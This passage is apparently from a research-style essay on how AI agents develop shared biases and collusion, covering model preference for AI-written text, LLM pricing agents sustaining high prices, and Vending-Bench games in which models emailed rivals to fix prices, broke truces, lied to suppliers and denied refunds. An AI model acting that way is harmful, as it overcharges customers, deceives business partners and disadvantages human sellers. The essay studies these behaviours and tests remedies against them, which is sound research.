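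*Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) counts as bias only the amount by which models' preference for model-written descriptions exceeds people's, to allow for the possibility that models write better descriptions. The reply accepts that the models choosing may be responding to a familiar style and not to the writer's identity. The effect on human sellers would be the same, and style is poor evidence about a product. The original study warns that people might have to pay for AI writing help just to get equal consideration.

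*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the results to test whether each model favours its own writing or models share a taste. The analysis adjusted for how attractive each writer's text was to all choosers and how much each chooser liked model-written text in general. Models chose their own product descriptions 78.8 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 77.5 per cent for the other combinations of writer and chooser. Across all three kinds of item, the estimated advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. An effect of a few points is still possible, but it would be far smaller than the shared preference for GPT-4's product descriptions. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses this interest, and the analysis uses public data.

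According to the University of Maryland's Smith School (2026), *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models may favour résumés written by the same model. This would give an advantage to applicants who happen to use the same model as the employer, whereas if all models preferred the same style, one polished résumé would work everywhere.

### Reputations built on random tasks

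In the studies described so far, the groups existed before the agents met. In *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, Guo and Xu (2026) gave agents numbers for names and randomly assigned them jobs, such as data scientist or janitor. Every agent had an 80 per cent chance of success at every job. The agents saw the results, talked to one another and then judged who suited which work.

Within a single run, the language models came to associate particular numbered agents strongly with particular jobs (association scores of 0.8 to 1). Over all runs, these associations averaged out almost evenly, so no number had an advantage from the start. The agents' reputations varied by chance from run to run, as an arbitrary convention would. When Guo and Xu replaced the numbers with descriptions of age, sex and appearance, the associations across all runs became uneven and matched social stereotypes.

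An AI boss that assigned jobs based on past results strengthened role stereotyping. The study's index of stereotyping averaged about 0.9 with a boss and 0.7 with random assignment. This happens because an agent that happens to succeed as a driver gets more driving work, so its record contains more successful driving and little evidence about anything else.

The size of the effect is hard to judge, because Guo and Xu devised the indices themselves and did not report what values chance would produce. The role index multiplies the share of the most common category by the natural logarithm of the number of categories. Suppose that an agent has done four random jobs from four categories, and that judgements of it merely reflect that work. Its most common category will account for 53 per cent of them on average, giving an index of 0.53 × ln 4, or about 0.74. The average over all experiments was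 0.79. For a second measure, a language model looked for stereotypes in the logs and found them in 99 to 100 per cent of cases, so this measure could hardly distinguish between conditions.

"Stereotype" may also be too strong a word, since these were beliefs about individuals, not groups. The jobs earned no points, so no agent lost points by being typecast as a janitor. If some jobs had earned more than others, the same process could have given equally able agents very unequal incomes.

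### Training data, wording and missing controls

A sceptic could say that none of this emerges from interaction, because language models were trained on a great deal of text about human groups, including Tajfel's experiments, and might be reproducing what it describes. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) asked 77 models to complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models without assistant training favoured their own group and disparaged others, even though they had no partners to learn from.

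Chen cites Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg's argument that researchers cannot tell emergent behaviour apart from leaked training data. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the naming-game researchers accept that contamination is a real problem but deny that it explains their results. Chen's strongest evidence that leakage does not explain favouritism is the reversal, in which agents favoured outsiders because their own group had done so. An agent reciting what it had read about minimal groups would not do this.

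This answers the objection that the models are reciting, but not a broader version of it. Language models learn in training to continue patterns in text, and the log contains such a pattern. On this view, the agents' habit of copying, and so their capacity to follow a norm, probably comes from training, and interaction within the group determines which norm they follow.

Wording is a more serious problem for measuring the size of the effects. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced GPT-4.1 mini's history effect from 3.77 to −0.10. On nine stronger models, the effect stayed above two points with all four wordings. Calling the groups "teams" raised the costless label effect to its maximum on two models. Studies also often lack controls. Chen cites a review by Zhou and others which found that 90 per cent of studies of language-model societies broke at least one principle of valid design.

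Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, call a regularity a norm only if group members sustain it by influencing one another and similar groups can settle on different versions. The preference for model-written text fails the first condition because each model chose alone, so it is a bias the models already had. Astra's even splitting probably fails the second, because freely formed groups almost never arrive at anything else.

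Even when agents start out biased, the effects of that bias can depend on the group. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100 agents that exchange opinions and learn whom to trust. Agreement builds trust, and trusted agents are more persuasive. Each agent has an arbitrary label, and some agents perceive more agreement than there is with those who share their label and less with everyone else. The population splits into two camps, which follow the labels if this bias is strong and common enough and are otherwise unrelated to them. The model assumes the individual bias, so it cannot explain where the bias comes from. But as in the naming games, testing agents individually would not reveal what the population will do.

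### Favouritism that pays and favouritism that costs

Agents in the bargaining models discriminate because they earn more by doing so, but Chen's agents had no such incentive. In a single decision with a stake, an agent earns most by keeping all ten points. GPT-5.6 Terra's label and history effects add up to the maximum of ten, so it kept nothing and gave everything to its own side. Gifts did not create new points, so even full repayment would only have returned what it gave.

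Models of self-interested agents don't fit this kind of favouritism well, and changing the payoffs may not be the best way to reduce it. Chen's results suggest that changing what agents see might work better, for example by showing a new group a record of equal sharing. Outside selection for high earners would also work against favouritism, since agents that gave their points away would be selected less often.

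Other cases lie in between. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, an agent's choices did not affect its own payoff, but other agents' choices could. If all agents always chose the most biased option and were favoured and unfavoured equally often, they would average 2.5 points per decision in the version with payoffs of 19 and −14, compared with −2 under the neutral option. In another version, with payoffs of 12 and −21, they would average −4.5, compared with 0 under the neutral option. Mutual favouritism would therefore benefit everyone in the first version and harm everyone in the second.

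The preference for model-written text also leaves the chooser no worse off, because both descriptions are of the same item. The human seller, who has no part in the choice, loses the sale. Laurito and colleagues did not test whether models would accept a worse product or a higher price because a model wrote the description. If models did, their users would have a reason to replace them. A preference that only decides between equally good offers gives users no such reason, so it could keep diverting sales from people as long as nobody measures it.

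## How repeated competition produces collusion

Unlike Chen's agents, which gave up points to favour their own group, sellers that collude sacrifice nothing. Each earns more, at customers' expense, as long as they all keep prices high.

### Why a single round ends in a price war

Suppose two sellers offer identical products and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. At the price that maximizes their combined profit, each seller earns 5 per round. If one charges slightly less, it gets all the customers and earns almost 10, while the other earns nothing. Each therefore has a reason to keep undercutting the other until the price falls to cost and neither makes a profit.

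Economists call this *Bertrand competition*. The competitive price is the one at which no seller gains in a single round by changing its price alone. If the products are identical, this price equals cost. If they differ a little, some customers stay with a more expensive seller, so the competitive price is above cost but below what a monopolist would charge. For the sellers, a single round is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and customers benefit when the sellers fail to cooperate.

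When the same sellers meet again and again, a price cut today can lead to lower profits tomorrow. The simplest strategy that uses this threat is the *grim trigger*: charge the high price as long as everyone has done so, and after any cut charge the competitive price for ever. Whether the threat works depends on four quantities:

- πC is what a seller earns per round while everyone keeps to the high price.
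- πD is what it earns in the round in which it undercuts the others.
- πN is what it earns per round at the competitive price, after collusion has broken down.
- δ, the *discount factor*, is what one unit of profit in the next round is worth now. It lies between 0 and 1, and is higher for a more patient seller. It can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round.

A seller that always keeps to the high price earns

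πC + δπC + δ²πC + … = πC/(1 − δ).

One that undercuts now earns πD once and πN ever after, which comes to

πD + δπN/(1 − δ).

Keeping to the high price is at least as good if πC ≥ (1 − δ)πD + δπN. Rearranging gives the condition for collusion:

δ ≥ (πD − πC)/(πD − πN).

The top of the fraction is what a seller gains by undercutting once. The bottom is how far its profit then falls.

For the two sellers above, πC is 5, πD is almost 10 and πN is 0, so δ must be at least (10 − 5)/(10 − 0) = ½. With n sellers, each gets only 10/n from collusion but could still take the whole 10 by undercutting. The condition becomes

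δ ≥ (10 − 10/n)/10 = 1 − 1/n.

Three sellers need a δ of at least 0.67, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9.

Punishment does not have to last forever. If two sellers return to the high price after T rounds of punishment, undercutting gains 5 now and loses 5 in each of those rounds, so the threat works if δ + δ² + … + δᵀ ≥ 1. One round of punishment is never enough. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54. Sellers must also be able to notice a cut, and they must be unsure when the competition will end. If everyone knows which round is the last, nothing deters a cut in that round, so nothing deters one in the round before, and so on back to the start.

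The condition does not depend on the profit being 10. If the sellers settled on a lower price that earned them 6 in total, δ would have to be at least (6 − 3)/6, which is again ½. Sellers patient enough to sustain the monopoly price can therefore sustain any lower price above cost. Charging the competitive price in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. The theory shows that collusion is possible, but it does not predict whether agents will reach it or at what price.

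### Programs that learn prices by trial and error

Many experiments on pricing use *Q-learning*, in which a program keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from charging each price in each situation. After every round it revises the estimate for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ is again the discount factor. The program tries many prices at random at first, and later mostly charges the one with the highest estimate. If its description of the situation includes the last round's prices, it can learn to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price.

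*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes the experiment that started the modern debate, in which Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) put two Q-learning programs in a market for slightly different products. The programs could not communicate and learned only from their own past profits, yet they came to charge more than the competitive price. When one program undercut the other, its rival responded with lower prices, and then both returned to the high price.

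Researchers dispute whether such results show a strategy or a failure to learn. Lee cites work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and others showing that prices can look collusive because programs explore too little. Suppose two programs happen to be charging a high price, and earning 5 each, when their random trials become rare. If neither has learned that a slightly lower price would bring in almost 10, both will keep charging the high price, even if neither would punish the other for cutting its price. Weisbuch's bargaining agents got stuck in a similar way when everyone asked for 30 per cent. According to Lee, Asker and others found that prices depend on whether a program also learns from the profits it would have made at prices it did not charge. A program that can calculate those profits will learn that undercutting is more profitable.

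The punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed are evidence that the high prices came from strategy rather than a failure to learn, since a program that had merely stopped exploring would not be expected to cut its price and then restore it. One experiment cannot show whether the same is true of other learning rules. Customers pay the same high price in both cases, so the distinction matters more to a designer. A better learner would correct a failure to learn but might make a strategy work more smoothly.

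Evidence also comes from real markets. In a study of German petrol stations by Assad and others, which Lee cites, margins rose where both stations in a local market had adopted pricing software, but not where only one had. This is consistent with collusion between the programs, although margins alone do not show how the software arrived at its prices.

### Language models told to maximise profit

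Q-learning programs need long and costly training, and competitors can exploit them, so it was unclear whether businesses would use them to set prices. Language models need no extra training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds in the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. Neither agent was told how demand worked or that its rival was a program.

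Both versions of the prompt made long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentioned collusion or retaliation. The first also told the agent not to do anything that undermined profitability. The second encouraged the agent to try risky or aggressive options and reminded it that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times.

In this market, a unit cost 1 to supply, the competitive price was about 1.47, and the price that would maximise the two sellers' joint profit was about 1.93. Agents with either prompt charged more than the competitive price. Those with the first prompt charged considerably more than those with the second, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and their combined profits came close to the monopoly level. When asked, agents with the first prompt correctly answered that undercutting sells more, so the reminder about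 lower prices gave the agents no new information. The wording seems to have changed what they paid attention to. Fish and colleagues report that the findings also held for GPT-5.2 set to reason at length.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched 88,419 sentences from the agents' plans for mentions of a price war. Only 239 mentioned one. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60 per cent of those 221 came from the first prompt. The team then went back to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its insights. The agent set a substantially higher price than it had originally. This is good evidence that such thoughts can raise prices, but weaker evidence that they were the main reason for high prices in the original runs, because so few sentences mentioned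 price wars.

The prices also fitted a pattern of rewards and punishments. When one agent lowered its price, the other tended to lower its own, and the effect faded over several rounds. Likewise, when one agent's price was high, the other tended to raise its own. But an agent that stayed close to its rival's last price would produce much the same pattern without intending to punish anyone.

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same difference between the prompts, but much less collusion. With the first prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price and about 5 per cent above the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was below the competitive level. The amount of collusion thus depends heavily on the model as well as the prompt's wording.

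### High prices without much punishment

Lee compared models by putting four sellers in a market like the one Fish and colleagues used. Each seller ran the cheapest model from one of four vendors, with reasoning at its lowest setting. Lee told the sellers in the prompt that the game would last an unknown number of rounds. With four sellers, the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The index in the table is 0 if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit. Each row covers 20 runs in which all four sellers used the same model, and the figures come from the last 50 of 200 rounds.

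| Model | Collusion index | Average price | Runs near monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 | 16 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 | 5 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | 2.62 | 4 |

In most runs, GPT-5 nano's prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, so its negative index does not mean that it competed. Its agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other sellers, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last.

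Four of the Gemini runs stayed at 3.00, the price that every Gemini agent charged in the first round. The demand formula implies that 93 per cent of customers buy nothing at that price. Each seller earned 0.03 per round, less than the 0.08 it would have earned under full competition. A seller that alone cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 0.54. Staying at 3.00 made no sense however much a seller valued future profit, because the supposed punishment for cutting its price, a return to competition, would have raised its earnings. The agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but in these four runs, at least, they had failed to learn a more profitable price.

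The successful runs are harder to classify. At the monopoly price, each of the four sellers earned 0.20. The most profitable price cut, to about 1.61, would have raised a seller's profit to 0.36 for one round. With these figures, the condition requires a δ of at least 0.56, so collusion was an equilibrium for a reasonably patient seller if the others punished cuts. But they seldom did so promptly. After round 30, Gemini sellers that were newly undercut by a rival lowered their price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18 per cent of the time. Prices seem to have stayed high mainly because agents had stopped trying to undercut one another.

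This differs from the reward-and-punishment pattern that Fish and colleagues found, and the agents in the two studies differed in several ways. For example, Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents explained their reasoning before setting a price, while Lee kept the agents' reasoning to a minimum. One mechanism may not explain every case of collusion between language models.

### What makes collusion fragile

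Real competitors may use different software, see different data and care about different time horizons. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of these differences with agents running DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. They set an agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to look when maximising profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
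|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2% or 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

The lower figure for the Q-learning program is from when it had stopped learning, and the higher one is from when it was still adapting. Unequal data weakened collusion, as the theory predicts, because an agent that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot reliably punish a price cut.

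Unequal patience need not prevent collusion. By the same reasoning as before, a seller that gets a share s of the profit will keep to the high price when δ is at least 1 − s. A seller with a δ of 0.3 needs 70 per cent of the profit, and one with a δ of 0.9 needs only 10 per cent. Two such sellers could therefore collude on unequal terms, though they would have to find those terms without discussing them. A seller that cares only about the current round will undercut whatever its share, so the 10 per cent increase with one short-sighted agent is larger than the simple theory predicts.

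The results for larger groups do not follow from the condition on δ alone either. Five sellers of identical products need a δ of 0.8, and agents told to maximise long-run profit should be more patient than that. They may have failed because five sellers find it harder than two to settle on a common price. The figure for three sellers may be high partly because additional sellers lower the competitive price from which Keppo and colleagues measured the increase. In Lee's market, for instance, the monopoly price is 54 per cent above the competitive price with four sellers and would be about 31 per cent above it with two.

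Different models can also collude with each other. When Lee mixed models, markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had an index of 0.92, higher than either model reached on its own. Markets with one seller of each model had an index of only 0.02. These results suggest that which models are mixed matters more than variety itself, but none of the differences between mixed and single-model markets remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures. The mix had a clearer effect on whether prices stabilized. Markets without GPT-5 nano settled on a price in at least 14 of 20 runs, while those with it did so in at most 5.

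The seller that raised the price did not benefit most. Gemini sellers started with the highest prices and stopped cutting them at the highest level, while their rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the customers. When two different models competed, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT-5 nano. An investigator who looked only for the seller that led prices up would miss the sellers that gained most.

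Developers may also remove some of this fragility by accident, because many now let one language model improve the instructions of another. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, had two agents compete under the same instructions, then gave the full record to another model, which rewrote the instructions to increase profit. Nobody in the experiment asked for collusion, but it became more orderly after three rounds of rewriting. Prices were steadier and each agent's profit was closer to its monopoly level, although total profit had barely changed. The rewritten instructions were to keep relative discounts stable and avoid ties, and they also worked in markets that the rewriting model had not seen. Only the difference between the start and the third round was statistically significant (p = 0.03), so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

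### Cartels in a simulated vending business

None of the agents discussed so far could talk to one another, but the company Andon Labs has tested agents that can. Its *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 used those emails to organise a cartel. According to the website Claude World, it persuaded all three of its rivals (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism reports that after the price of water rose to $3, the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" It had been instructed to make money, and nobody had suggested a cartel.

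Sellers who make such agreements are still tempted to undercut each other. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes a later game with three models in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost the sellers $1.50 each, for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol lowered its own price to $2.14. If customers always choose the cheapest machine, undercutting raises a seller's profit for each drink sold at that location from about 22 cents (a third of the sales at a 65-cent margin) to 64 cents (all of the sales at a 64-cent margin). By the condition above, a seller should resist this temptation only if its δ is at least 0.66. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for the model Kimi.

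Models with the same goal differ widely in how often they form cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors. In other business simulations, reported in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but this did not fully explain the difference in cartel formation. With only 12 runs per model, chance could account for part of that difference.

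The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 was larger. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. The comparison is imperfect because the two models faced different rivals, and none of Opus 5.5's rivals colluded either. It still suggests that a model can know that collusion is possible, have a reason to want the profit, and refuse. However, Opus 5.5 continued to lie to suppliers and deny customers refunds.

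TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed dividing up products or setting minimum prices. Antitrust law generally requires proof of an agreement. The vending cartels made their agreements in writing, but in the other experiments the sellers did not communicate with each other, so the only evidence was their prices and private plans.

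### What chance decides and what payoffs select

Sellers can also collude without settling on a common price. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and others (2024) in which two language models each chose how much of two goods to supply, and the price of each good fell as its total supply rose. Economists call this *Cournot competition*. Each model had lower costs for one of the goods. Without communicating, they divided the market, each withdrawing from the good that the other could supply more cheaply. This reduced the competition that would have held prices down.

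Many features of collusion could have been different. Claude sellers in Lee's experiment settled on prices anywhere from 1.75 to 2.25, and a floor of $2.20 would have served the vending cartel about as well as one of $2.15. If two sellers with equal costs divided two products between them, their profits would be the same whichever product each took. Some features are less arbitrary. Sometimes habit narrows the range of outcomes more than the payoffs do, as when every Claude seller opened at 2.50. In Lin and others' market, costs decided how the sellers divided the goods.

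The harm to customers is not arbitrary in this way, because an agent that seeks profit has a reason to prefer patterns in which customers pay more, up to the monopoly price. Developers who keep the most profitable agents or instructions also select for such patterns. In Lee's market, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises the four sellers' combined profit by 0.48 per round and lowers customers' benefit by 0.66, on the standard measure for this kind of demand, which Lee also uses. Customers lose more than sellers gain partly because the share of customers who buy nothing rises from 2 to 24 per cent.

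Repeated interaction can sustain helpful cooperation as well as collusion. Suppose two agents run separate servers and can help each other during busy periods. Helping lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If both help, each gains 1. An agent that accepts help and refuses to give it gains 2, and if neither helps, both get 0. Cooperation continues if δ ≥ (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = ½, the same condition as for the two colluding sellers. Both arrangements need patience, a record of past behaviour and a credible response to cheating. Someone who saw only the agents' payoffs could not tell the two cases apart, even though the servers' users get better service and the sellers' customers pay more.

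Making agents forget earlier rounds or care less about the future would weaken collusion, but it would weaken the servers' cooperation just as much. A remedy that targets only collusion has to depend on how the agents' behavior affects customers.

### Remedies tested on agents

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude, which has had mixed results in experiments. Garra added a warning to the prompts of the DeepSeek agents, which lowered prices but did not always bring them down to the competitive level. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, gave agents a written constitution that prohibited collusion and found no reliable improvement. An instruction does not change the profit from collusion, so its effect depends on how much weight a model gives to the prohibition when it conflicts with the model's goal.

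A penalty changes the payoffs. Suppose the two sellers earn a joint profit of 10 at the high price, and each pays an expected penalty of 2 in any round in which it charges that price or just below it. Collusion then earns each seller 3, undercutting earns about 8, and the competitive price still earns nothing, so the minimum δ needed to sustain collusion rises from 0.5 to 0.625. With a penalty of 5, collusion earns nothing, and no seller has a reason to take part.

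The form of the penalty also affects prices. Garra based one remedy on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine does not affect the price that an established cartel eventually charges, because the fine is the same at every price. Damages that grow with the overcharge lower that price. If sellers have a one-in-three chance of paying three times what they overcharged, they pay back the whole overcharge on average. When Garra subtracted expected damages from the agents' profits, prices under the more collusive prompt fell close to the competitive level, and the difference between the two prompts was no longer significant.

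Garra's third remedy, adding a seller that set its prices at random, had the largest effect. The agents' prices fell below even the competitive level for a market with such a seller. Customers would welcome this at first, but real companies might leave a market where prices stayed that low. Before the remedies, these agents had colluded much less than GPT-4, so the experiment does not show whether the remedies would work on a more collusive model.

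Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a fuller system of public rules in a Cournot market modelled on Lin and others' experiment. A published document listed the states a seller could be in, what evidence would move it from one to another, which penalties would follow and how it could regain good standing. One program searched the public results for signs of market division, and another applied only the penalties the document allowed and kept a permanent log. Neither program could change a seller's decisions directly. The researchers compared this system with the written constitution and with no rules at all, using three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each condition.

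The rules with penalties lowered the average collusion score from 3.1 to 1.8. Severe collusion fell from 45 runs (50 per cent) to 5 (5.6 per cent), and the runs included models from different vendors. The score reflects how far the sellers specialised and how concentrated the market became, so it measures customers' savings only indirectly. Sellers that learned which signs the program looked for might also find a form of collusion that it missed, which is one reason to combine such rules with statistical audits of prices.

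The system also needs an operator that can see every seller's results and impose a cost on each seller. A platform that hosts all the sellers could do this fairly easily. A regulator would first have to obtain the data from separate companies, and usually prove a violation before it could collect a penalty.

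## How punishment sustains almost any rule

A platform can use penalties to break up collusion, and sellers can use price wars to sustain it. Both punishments work by making it unprofitable to depart from a pattern of behaviour, whatever the pattern is. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, gives a general version of this result. As Anagnou and Salge summarise it, punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, regardless of its other consequences. Which behaviour a group enforces depends on accidents of history, so different groups enforce different customs. Boyd and Richerson's examples include wearing a tie, being kind to animals and eating the brains of dead relatives.

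### When the fine exceeds the gain

Suppose that ten agents share a computer and fine one another 3 points for breaking any of these rules:

| Rule | Gain from breaking it once | Effect of the breach on others | Net result after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use no more than your share of the processor | 2 | The other nine lose 6 in total | −1 |
| Begin every message with a code word | 1 | None | −2 |
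| Do not trade with yellow agents, who are outside the group | 2 | A yellow agent gains 2 | −1 |

Every agent would break all three rules if there were no fines, but with fines no agent gains by breaking any rule alone, so keeping each rule is an equilibrium. If agents fine only some breaches, a rule holds as long as the average fine per breach exceeds the gain from breaking it. That requires fining more than two thirds of breaches of the processor and trading rules, but only a third of breaches of the code-word rule. The calculation does not include the effect on others. The code-word rule is pointless, but it is the easiest to sustain because agents have the least to gain by breaking it.

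All three rules are norms in Skyrms's sense, since sanctions back them, but their effects on the agents' payoffs differ greatly. If everyone overused the processor, each agent would gain 2 points and lose 6, so the first rule leaves each agent 4 points better off. Under the code-word rule, the sender loses 1 point per message. Under the trading rule, both sides lose 2 points for every trade it prevents. Only the choice of code word makes no difference to anyone; the rule requiring one is slightly substantive, because everyone would save effort in an equilibrium without it.

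### Who pays for punishing

So far, punishers have lost no points by imposing fines. If a punisher loses 1 point for each fine, an agent that keeps the rules but never fines anyone earns more than a punisher. When agents copy whoever earns most, punishing dies out and agents again gain by breaking the rules. *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) uses the term *second-order free riders* for agents that cooperate but leave the punishing to others.

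In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed an answer, the *metanorm*, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. If the group also fines agents 3 points for ignoring a breach, an agent that ignores one saves 1 point but loses 3. Axelrod simulated agents that differed in boldness (how readily they broke a rule when others might see) and vengefulness (how likely they were to punish a breach they saw). With a metanorm, a rule against cheating could take hold. However, running the simulations for longer or changing the settings slightly can give the opposite result.

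A metanorm also has to be enforced, so somebody must punish those who don't punish the non-punishers. Boyd and Richerson's agents punish failures to punish at every level, without end. Henrich and Boyd accept the logic but doubt that people behave this way. They argue that a slight tendency to copy the majority is enough to sustain punishment.

In their model, a behaviour spreads partly because it earns more and partly because it is already common. Let α be the weight of the second influence, between 0 and 1. Without punishment, α would have to exceed one half to keep agents cooperating, and copying that strong would stop any new practice from spreading, however useful. Sustaining punishment takes far less. When nearly everyone cooperates, only occasional mistakes need punishing, so an agent that never punishes saves very little. The weight needed is roughly

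α ≈ eφ/ρ,

where e is the rate of mistakes, φ the cost of punishing and ρ the cost to the agent punished. If agents make mistakes 2 per cent of the time, punishing costs 1 and the fine is 3, α needs to be only about 0.7 per cent.

Higher levels of punishment can be sustained by an even weaker tendency to copy the majority, because agents have to punish a non-punisher only after one agent has broken the rule by mistake and another has mistakenly let it pass. At some level, even the weakest such tendency outweighs the benefit of not punishing. Punishment at that level then makes it worthwhile to punish at the level below, and so on down to the original rule. The language models in the naming games and in Chen's experiments copied other agents much more strongly than this. That may make them good at sustaining punishment, for bad rules as well as good ones.

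A designer can avoid the problem of who bears the burden of punishing by building the penalty into each agent. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, gave agents an internal penalty for breaking any norm they believed the group followed. The agents inferred the norms by watching one another, and the norms survived as newcomers replaced experienced members. If agents are sure enough that a set of norms holds, a high enough internal penalty guarantees that the set stays stable, whether the norms are good or bad.

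### Pointless rules as a source of information

The pointless rules that punishment can sustain may be waste, but *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that they can also be useful. The paper calls a rule *silly* if following it gives nobody else a direct material benefit, and *important* if it does. It stresses that a silly rule may mean a great deal to the people who follow it.

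Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke, though a cold arrow works too. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock his arrows, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village.

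Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain silly rules as a way for members to see whether their group still enforces its rules. In their model, agents can leave the group at any time. They meet in pairs, and a rule-breaker threatens one of the two. If the other is a punisher, the rule-breaker complies. Under an important rule, the threatened agent gains 1 if its partner is a punisher and loses 1 if not, so belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Under a silly rule, nothing is at stake, but the agent still learns whether its partner punishes.

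In simulated groups of 100 agents, 60 per cent were punishers. The simulation then reduced the agents' confidence, so that each still expected 60 per cent of the group to be punishers but based this estimate on the equivalent of two observations instead of fifty. One meeting with a non-punisher then lowered an agent's estimate to 40 per cent, rather than 59. A little bad luck can therefore lead agents to leave a group worth staying in.

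Silly rules reduced this danger. When they governed nine interactions in ten, agents made about nine safe observations for every risky one. If signalling a willingness to punish reduced an agent's payoff little enough, about 75 per cent of groups with this many silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members left. Each time step was long enough for about one important interaction per agent. In groups with fewer silly rules, even the groups that survived lost most of their members before they stabilised. When only 40 per cent of members were punishers, leaving was the right choice, and groups with many silly rules broke up faster.

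This benefit depends on the rules taking few points from agents. When agents were already confident and signalling took 0.02 points per interaction, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly because punishers lost more than they gained. An agent is the threatened party half the time, so with 60 per cent punishers an important interaction is worth 0.1 points on average. If nine silly interactions accompany each important one, a punisher gains that 0.1 but loses 0.2 to signalling.

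### The poisonous berry and the harmless one

Silly rules can also give agents practice at following and enforcing rules. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, trained neural networks to forage for berries in a simulated world. Each population had 12 agents, eight of which played together for 1,000 steps at a time. The agents began by acting at random and learned only from what they saw and the points they received.

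A berry was worth 4 points. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, further berries were worth only 1 point each. By then the agent had usually eaten many other berries, which made the cause hard to learn. Agents could also fire a beam at one another. The agent that fired lost 20 points, and the target lost 35.

The researchers compared three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it looked a different colour to the others, and any agent that hit this marked agent gained 15 points instead of losing 20. In the third, a harmless berry was also taboo.

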